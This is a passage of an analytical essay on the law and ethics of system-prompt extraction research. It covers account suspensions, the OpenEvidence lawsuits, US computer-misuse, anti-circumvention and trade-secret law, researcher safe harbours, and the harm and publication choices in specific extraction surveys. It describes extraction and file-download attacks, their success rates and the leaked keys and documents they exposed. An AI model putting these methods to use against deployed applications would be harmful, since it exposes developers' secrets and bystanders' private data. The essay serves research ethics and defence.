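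The connection with the television is unproven. log4j's post about the ban didn't mention it, and by 28 October OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity it had flagged. It is also unclear whether log4j had applied for any of OpenAI's programmes for security researchers. Other users said they had lost accounts for the same stated reason. One reported that OpenAI rejected an appeal in under an hour, and another that repeated appeals got an account restored in about 20 minutes. Nobody has verified these reports, and OpenAI has published no figures on such suspensions, so there is no way to estimate how often they happen.

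IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, later said on X that users shouldn't lose their accounts just for reverse-engineering devices, that the blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing the problem. His response supports the claim that OpenAI's safeguards catch some legitimate work, but it doesn't establish what happened to log4j.

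Log4j wasn't trying to extract anything from ChatGPT either. Someone testing extraction probably runs a higher risk, because their messages are actual attacks on the product. Kiến Thức notes that jailbreaks and prompt injection can themselves lead to action against an account.

Companies have good reasons to police accounts. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes criminals in Cambodia who used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and fake job advertisements that were probably meant to lure people into forced labour. OpenAI banned their accounts and tried to stop them from opening new ones. A provider that reacts quickly to suspicious activity gives such people less time to use its service, but it will also suspend some researchers.

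### What terms and researcher programmes permit

The terms of use that OpenEvidence quotes in its complaint forbid any attempt to "circumvent any protective technological measure associated with the Services". They also forbid searching the service with scripts, bots or similar tools, and allow only ordinary web browsers. The ban on scripts would rule out an automated survey even if every question were harmless.

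Some companies publish exceptions for security research, but these don't always cover extraction studies. IBM authorises good-faith testing but excludes tests that extract data. Testers who come across proprietary information or trade secrets must stop, notify IBM and tell nobody else. If a system prompt counts as proprietary, the tester would have to stop at the first convincing leak and could not repeat the query ten times.

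GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses broader wording. It treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under US computer-misuse and copyright law, promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations, and grants a limited exemption from its other site policies. The policy is a useful model because it covers several legal risks in one text, though it applies only to research within GitHub's own bug bounty programme.

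OpenAI's programmes for security researchers offer a different kind of permission, though applying doesn't guarantee a place. CafeF describes two of them. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, reduces refusals for verified defenders who analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. Daybreak gives approved organisations access to stronger tools, and its upper tier includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released on 10 August. In OpenAI's own tests, this model completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol.

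Both programmes let people use a model to examine other software. Attacking the model's own hidden instructions requires separate permission, and a tester may need both. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes how a security company, Hacktron, found flaws in OpenAI's systems using a version of Claude with looser restrictions for authorised researchers. Anthropic had approved Hacktron's use of the tool, and OpenAI's bug bounty programme covered the systems it tested.

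### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and its co-founder, Louis Mullie, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had opened an account in September 2024 using the identification number of a medical professional in Florida, and that on or around 9 November he had sent dozens of requests designed to extract the system prompt.

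Pathway Medical's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), they described the core of the complaint as a single 15-minute chat. They wrote that Mullie is licensed in Canada, has no American number, and had registered with his real name and email address. They added that OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid numbers to try Pathway's product.

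OpenEvidence was in a much better position than an outside researcher to find out whether anything had leaked, because it had the real prompt and records of Mullie's messages. Yet it alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained the prompt, a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. The complaint also leaves out the chatbot's replies. According to Pathway, they all said, in varying words, that the question was outside the chatbot's scope. If so, the leakage rate in that chat was zero. OpenEvidence argued that Pathway might have used other accounts that OpenEvidence hadn't found.

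The case ended without a decision on whether prompt extraction is unlawful. Doximity, an American company that OpenEvidence was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence then withdrew the Pathway suit on 23 October 2025 "without prejudice", which means it can bring the claims again. OpenEvidence said it would pursue them in the Doximity case instead.

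OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, but the terms weren't immediately available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity case was still going in late November 2025, when two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss the suit. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* suggests that the case could set a precedent on whether prompting a model can amount to trade-secret theft or computer fraud.

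### Four separate legal exposures

OpenEvidence made several legal claims over the same chat. Each has its own requirements, so a researcher could be safe from one and still face another.

| Claim | Roughly what the company must show | Pathway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The user agreed to the terms and broke them, causing harm | The complaint doesn't make out a breach |
| Computer misuse | The user entered a computer without permission, or went beyond the permission they had | The law doesn't apply to public websites |
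| Anti-circumvention | The user bypassed a technical lock on a copyrighted work | The complaint doesn't describe circumvention |
| Trade secrets | The user obtained or used valuable secret information by improper means | OpenEvidence identified no trade secret and no theft |

Breach of contract is the easiest violation to commit, since terms that forbid an attempt apply even if the attempt fails. The company may close the account rather than sue, and a lawsuit may not succeed. In March 2024 a US court dismissed X Corp.'s lawsuit accusing the Center for Countering Digital Hate of breaking X's terms while doing public-interest research, according to the Knight Institute's *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024). That decision concerned research on a social network and doesn't give AI researchers a general right to ignore terms of service.

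The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, allows both prosecution and private lawsuits. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they only use permitted access for a bad purpose. This helps a researcher who types questions into a public chatbot, but it is unclear whether a system prompt is off limits if the chatbot will output it.

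Using false credentials weakens a researcher's legal position, as does continuing after the company objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which Pathway cites, an appeals court held that a company lacked permission once Facebook had told it in writing to stop. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway returned to its platform after receiving a similar letter in December 2024. OpenEvidence also said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking the accounts. Private suits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually require a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

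The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. This policy doesn't bind private companies, and states have their own laws. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a claim under California's computer-access law survived an early challenge because the plaintiff alleged that a competitor had bypassed technical measures without permission. The case was about copying data from a website, but a company could make a similar allegation about someone bypassing a chatbot's safeguards.

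Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, its anti-circumvention provision, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. OpenEvidence said that it encrypted its code and had trained its model to resist extraction attempts. Encryption is the usual kind of access control. It is unsettled whether a model's tendency to refuse also counts as one, and it seems a poor fit, since the tester only asks a question and the model generates the answer.

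Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for one that would also cover tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian declined in October 2024 on the Register's advice. The Register had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. This reasoning is persuasive for suspensions, because a company can close an account whether or not section 1201 applies. But the refusal left researchers with no assurance that they were safe from a claim like OpenEvidence's. The next regular review is due in 2027.

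The decision doesn't make extraction illegal, because a tester who has bypassed no technical lock doesn't need an exemption.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law firm Mayer Brown points out a weakness in relying on this law for AI systems, which are built to answer requests and can therefore disclose the information they contain. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover a system prompt. This advice doesn't prevent a company from claiming its prompt as a trade secret, but a defendant could cite it, along with leakage rates near 90%, to argue that instructing the model not to reveal the prompt was not reasonable protection.

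US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as improper, so a researcher who uses their own name has a better argument than one who poses as a doctor. OpenEvidence called benchmarking, or testing a competitor's outputs, widely accepted. It compared benchmarking to tasting a rival's soda, and prompt injection to sneaking in for the recipe. The distinction is less clear for prompt stealing attacks such as PRSA, which reconstruct the prompt from the outputs.

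### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies voluntarily adopt two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and how they report flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts because of such work. Researchers surveying live products need both, because a promise not to sue does little to help them if they lose their accounts during testing.

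The researchers have duties in return. Longpre and colleagues extend the Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research to other unwanted behaviour in AI systems. Researchers must test solely to find or fix a flaw, avoid harm to individuals and the public, use what they learn mainly to improve safety, and follow the company's rules on disclosure. A competitor who wanted to copy a prompt wouldn't qualify, so under the proposal companies could still pursue the kind of theft that OpenEvidence alleged.

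Companies give some researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues say these programmes are too selective. Many researchers believe that knowing someone at OpenAI improves their chances of getting in, and some applicants never receive an answer. A company that chooses its own testers can also favour people who share its views. Longpre adds in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers may fear that testing a company will hurt their chances of working there.

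*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. In February 2025, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that none of the seven leading developers in the 2024 study offered comprehensive protection. The brief and the study come from the same group of researchers, so the brief isn't independent confirmation.

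The hardest practical problem is telling researchers from criminals, who could also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. A company could let trusted universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets a protected account, or it could give suspended researchers a clear explanation and a real chance to appeal. The first would probably work better during a survey because the account stays open throughout, while an appeal that takes a month would leave a gap in a study with weekly tests. But the first might exclude people like log4j, who may have no institution to vouch for them and would find an appeal more useful.

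### HackerOne's framework and its limits

HackerOne runs a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws. In January 2026 it introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also agrees to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

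HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection afterwards. Adopting the text doesn't change what the company has opened to testing. If a programme covers a company's website but not its chatbot, the safe harbour doesn't bring the chatbot into scope.

These commitments deal mainly with the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne's announcement includes no promise to keep a researcher's account open. The "limited" exemption from the terms of service might protect the account, depending on how far it goes.

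HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the text. It lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, Uber and others as organisations that trust HackerOne, but these customers haven't necessarily adopted it. Companies that have adopted it display a badge on their programme page, so a tester can check each company's page.

The older version, for ordinary security research, gives a rough idea of how many programmes might have the AI version. HackerOne introduced the older one in 2022 and now switches it on by default for new programmes. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it on 171 of the 590 programmes that one account could see in May 2026, or 29%. pwnkit, a software vendor, keeps its data private, so nobody else can check the count. The AI version is newer and companies have to opt in, so fewer programmes probably have it.

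The AI version covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, because a company can't give permission on behalf of someone else. This matters a great deal for deployed agents, which often combine several companies' work. A travel planner in an application store might involve four of them:

| Party | What it can permit |
|---|---|
| Developer of the travel planner | Extraction of its own prompt and files |
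| Application store | Automated messages from a test account |
| Company that makes the model | Attempts to bypass the model's safeguards |
| Mapping service | Requests to its own servers |

Both the developer and the store need to adopt the safe harbour, because otherwise the store can still suspend the tester or the developer can still claim that the tester took a trade secret. The promise to support researchers against claims by others would help, but it doesn't prevent those claims.

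A survey like the one in 2026 would need permission from more than the six platforms, because the extracted prompts belong to as many as 1,200 developers. A researcher can instead plant a secret in their own test application, which requires permission only from the platform and, if a different company makes the model, from that company. But this test can't show how many real applications leak.

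## Harm to third parties, disclosure and publication

Even a researcher with permission from the platform and the developer can harm people who don't know about the test. For example, an application's files may name customers or patients, and a successful extraction shows their details to the researcher.

### Who can be harmed

The clearest case in the 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues is a travel planner whose system prompt contained a live key to Amap, a mapping service. Anyone with the key could have sent requests to Amap in the developer's name. Enough requests might have used up the developer's quota and left the planner's users without routes.

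The researchers only wanted to know whether the application would reveal its instructions. They didn't know the key was there until the application printed it, so they couldn't choose to leave it out. A much smaller survey would probably have run into the same problem. At the rates the survey found, testing 50 randomly chosen applications would have a 51% chance of exposing at least one access secret and a 73% chance of exposing somebody's personal details.

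| Who | How a test can harm them |
|---|---|
| Developer | Exposes keys, personal details or a prompt that a rival could copy, and may run up charges for outside services |
| People named in the files | Shows their private information to strangers |
| Other users | May use up a shared quota, or reveal notes about them in an agent's memory |
| Platform | Adds traffic and may expose its own defence rules |
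| Owners of uploaded material | Makes further copies of their books or internal documents |

The developer's consent doesn't protect everyone in this table. Shen and colleagues downloaded knowledge files from strangers' GPTs and reviewed 566 PDFs, 163 of which carried an explicit notice forbidding reproduction. Some were internal forms from a listed company worth about $400 million, and others were training materials for certification exams that cost over $2,000. The people who uploaded these files may have had no right to share them or to allow a researcher to copy them.

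An agent with tools can also do damage during the test. If a live stock-control agent treats an attack query as a real request and places an order, repeating the query ten times could place ten orders.

### How the 2026 survey limited the damage

Yang and colleagues say they followed each platform's rate limits and usage policies and cleared the chat history after each session. They stored the prompts on servers that only authorised researchers could access, and deleted them after reporting the leaks. In their results, they include no verbatim prompts from the tested applications and identify the platforms only by letter. A legal expert at their institution supervised the work. The institution had no formal review board for this kind of security research, so the study went through an internal ethics review.

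These safeguards deal well with a leaked key, which does little further harm if few people see it and the developer soon cancels it. The internal review is harder to assess, because the researchers don't say who carried it out or whether it led to any changes. They also don't quote the platforms' terms, so readers can't check how an automated survey of extraction attacks complied with those terms.

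The researchers' ethics statement covers developers, platform operators and the research community. Its largest gap is that it leaves out ordinary users and the people named in an application's files, even though some of the applications exposed text from private documents.

Shen and colleagues took more care over this. Their institution's ethics board approved the study, they discarded personal information before storing anything, and they labelled the files themselves so that no outsider would see them. A survey of system prompts could go further by using a script to mask anything resembling a key, email address or phone number before a person reads the output. The script would still miss a patient's name in an ordinary sentence, so researchers would also need to restrict access to the output.

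Researchers can also test fewer applications. The number of people exposed grows in proportion to the sample, but precision improves only with its square root. If the 1,200 applications were a random sample, the margin of error on the overall leakage rate would be about 1.8 percentage points either way. With 300 applications it would be 3.6 points, and the test would expose about four sets of access secrets instead of 17. Estimates for rare leaks would be much rougher. The 95% range for the share of applications exposing access secrets would widen from about 0.8–2.3% to 0.4–3.4%. This is easier to accept if the study is mainly about how often prompts leak than if it is mainly about what they contain.

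### What *Just Ask* released

*Just Ask* takes nearly the opposite approach to publication. According to a footnote, its code, data and extracted files are available on GitHub. The paper's public gallery, *System Prompt Open* (2026), has displayed extracted text from 45 models and coding agents since February 2026. *Just Ask* does, however, redact sensitive parts of the models' replies in its example logs.

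*Just Ask* argues in its ethics appendix that the attack needs only the access any customer already has, and that defenders can't protect themselves against methods they don't know about. It says the researchers used legitimate accounts, did not bypass authentication and extracted nothing beyond system prompts.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers describe their contribution as making extraction more systematic and efficient, and that also helps attackers. In their test on Claude Sonnet 4, the agent reached a similarity of 0.867 within five attempts, while random choice among the same techniques needed ten. They also write that extracted prompts can reveal anti-jailbreak rules and the limits of content filters, which would help someone plan an attack. This is a good reason to tell the companies, but also a reason not to publish the extracted prompts.

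The appendix says the researchers follow "coordinated disclosure principles" because their findings concern general weaknesses rather than specific deployments, although the study targets specific products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI. Coordinated disclosure normally means telling the affected company privately and giving it time to act before publication. The appendix doesn't name any company that the researchers told or mention a waiting period, but they may have contacted companies without recording it.

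*Just Ask* was less likely than the store survey to expose private individuals. Most of its targets belong to AI companies, whose prompts are unlikely to contain someone's home address. The Grok, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI prompts were already public, and most of the other extracted texts are generic. The case against releasing the prompts is therefore strongest for the fairly few that are accurate, detailed and from closed products.

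### The Menlo principles and conference rules

*The Menlo Report* (2012) is the best-known ethical guide for computer security research. It adapts the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth about law and the public interest. The US Department of Homeland Security has archived the Menlo Report, but security researchers haven't agreed on a replacement.

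| Principle | What it asks of researchers | The 2026 survey | *Just Ask* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Seek informed consent and respect people affected indirectly | Told 368 developers, but only after testing | Mentions no consent or notice |
| Beneficence | Reduce probable harm and weigh it against the benefits | Restricted access to the prompts, then deleted them | Argues that openness helps defenders |
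| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Many developers who bore the risk also received a warning | Companies bear the risk, and anyone can use the results |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and be accountable | Had legal supervision, but withheld the evidence | Says it used legitimate access, and released the evidence |

The survey does better on the first two principles, but *Just Ask* does better on openness, which is part of the fourth. Outsiders can examine the texts extracted in *Just Ask* for signs of invention, but they can't check the 1,064 applications that the survey classed as leaking, because the researchers deleted the prompts.

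Conference rules are more specific. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, requires final papers for its 2026 event to analyze how the work affects each group of stakeholders or justify another approach. *Just Ask* wasn't subject to this rule because it was a poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its appendix would probably need more work to comply, because it discusses benefits to society and possible misuse but doesn't analyze the effects on each group. The survey includes a stakeholder analysis, with the gaps already described.

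*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on the first step, identifying the stakeholders, and discusses how the choice of method affects who they are. For example, if a researcher moves from a test account to a stranger's application, everyone mentioned in that stranger's files becomes a stakeholder.

In its *Ethics and Etiquette* rules for February 2027, the Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference asks for clear evidence that a study meets ethical standards and warns that it may reject papers that raise significant concerns. A statement that the study follows coordinated disclosure would be weak evidence without a recipient or a date.

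USENIX may soon loosen its written ethics requirements. The preliminary call for its 2027 conference only recommends an ethics appendix, though it still requires one on open science, which covers the data and code behind a paper. The 2026 rules allow for artifacts that can't be made available if the open science appendix addresses this (USENIX), so researchers may not have to publish extracted prompts.

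### Testing without consent

The main argument against asking first is that it changes the result. A developer who knows a test is coming may remove a key or add a line about secrecy, and the survey would then measure how well developers prepare for tests. Developers who agree may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 30% agree and 70% of their applications leak, while 95% of the others do. The true rate is

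0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 95% = 87.5%

but a survey limited to volunteers would report 70%.

Asking can also be impossible, since many developers provide no contact details.

The case for consent is that developers published their applications for people to use, and never agreed to take part in a study. Many told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a researcher can read that request only by going against it. Researchers therefore can't assume that developers would have agreed. This doesn't settle whether consent is required, because a criminal would ignore the request too, and the developer is better off knowing that it fails.

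US federal rules for research on people allow a review board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. A survey of leakage could probably meet the second condition, but it is doubtful that the risk is minimal when some prompts contain home addresses. An independent board should judge that risk, rather than the researchers. Many boards would treat a survey of chatbots as research on software, so the researchers would need to tell them that the results may include people's private details.

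As a compromise, a platform could tell all its developers that approved researchers may test their applications at some point in the next year, and let them opt out. Few developers would stay on guard for a year, so the results would be less distorted than if they were warned the day before. People named in the files still wouldn't have agreed, so the masking and access restrictions would remain necessary.

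### When a test application is enough

Researchers who only want to know whether a platform has a particular flaw, or whether a defence works, can test their own application.

Shen and colleagues tested defences against file downloads on 12 GPTs they built themselves, using stories written by a model as the files. One defensive instruction blocked every download when it was the whole system prompt, but none when they combined it with any of three ordinary prompts. Another instruction, which explicitly banned downloading and copying, let through 25% of the files with one of those prompts and none with the other two. The tests gave useful evidence of how defences interact with prompts without exposing anyone's files.

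Yang and colleagues tested their defence on three agents they had deployed themselves. One had a short persona, one had a long set of rules and one searched a knowledge base. Putting an experimental defence into a real business's agent could have broken the agent.

Researchers can't use replicas to find out what real developers put in their prompts and files. They could not have discovered a listed company's internal forms in the store by testing 12 invented GPTs, or the key that a developer had left in the travel planner's prompt by testing a replica of it. To study this, they need real applications, but they can first use a replica to check that the attack works, that it triggers no unwanted actions and that the masking script catches fake keys.

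### What vendors and developers did with the reports

All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Two of them, Alibaba and Baidu, rated the leaks as medium severity and gave the researchers bounty acknowledgements. The researchers were still waiting to hear about fixes when they wrote the study. They don't report retesting the applications, so it is unclear how many stopped leaking.

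Contacting individual developers produced more visible results. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract their prompts. Some removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys, including the travel planner's Amap key. That cancellation is probably the strongest argument for the survey, because anyone who asked the right question could have obtained the key, and it might have stayed exposed if nobody had tested the application.

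In its bug bounty policy, which Yang and colleagues quote from a 2025 page, OpenAI says that model safety issues fit such programmes poorly because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This reasonably describes a model's general tendency to repeat its instructions, which no single patch will remove. But it fits poorly with a key in a prompt, which the developer can cancel in minutes, or the download flaw that Shen and colleagues reported to OpenAI, where the platform failed to enforce its own restriction. OpenAI acknowledged that report.

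A tester may therefore get a better response by reporting specific faults separately from the general weakness, and by sending each report to whoever can fix the problem. The tester should check whether the bounty programme currently covers prompt disclosure before starting, because the quoted sentence doesn't mention system prompts and companies revise their rules. A programme that excludes the finding may still accept the report, but the company may not pay for it or authorise the test.

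### Publishing the extracted text

Publishing extracted prompts lets other people check claims about their accuracy. In March 2026 Claude Code's source code leaked through a file in a public software registry, and the *Just Ask* researchers compared it with the prompts they had extracted in January. *System Prompt Open* reports a match of 85–95%, but also lists the errors. One extraction missed two whole sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on code style, and another included reasons that weren't in the source. The researchers could have made this comparison privately, but because the extracted text is public, others can check it too.

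The risk of publishing a prompt depends partly on how hard it is to extract. After a single request, most of the models in *Just Ask* gave an answer that the researchers accepted as the prompt. If those answers are real prompts, publishing them saves an attacker very little work. The argument that anyone could have extracted the prompt is weakest for the few models that needed longer conversations.

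Publishing an inaccurate extraction can harm a company in a different way, because readers may blame it for a rule it never wrote. The gallery's maintainers invite visitors to submit more prompts and tell them that higher consistency means a more reliable result. But a model can be fairly consistent and still wrong, as were the models that named the wrong developer. The instructions for contributors don't include notifying the company first. A disclaimer on the same page forbids unauthorised extraction and prompt theft, but the maintainers have no obvious way to enforce it once the text is public.

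Withholding everything also prevents outsiders from checking the 2026 survey's findings. The survey itself benefited from other people's decisions to publish, since two of the agents in its case study use prompts from public GitHub collections, one of which is called Leaked-GPTs.

Waiting before publication helps most with keys, because the developer can replace them. It helps less with instructions, since a new version often keeps most of the old text, as Claude Code 2.0 did with its tool descriptions, so an attacker could learn a good deal about the current prompt from an old one.

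For a survey of small developers, it is probably better to publish the queries, the scoring rule and a verdict for each anonymised application, and to keep the masked outputs for a fixed period. An independent researcher could then rescore a random sample of the outputs on a secure server. If a random sample of 100 contained no mistaken verdicts, readers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the verdicts were mistaken, even though no prompts had been published. The researcher would still have to tell real prompts from invented ones, so the sample should include as many applications as possible whose developers have confirmed the text.
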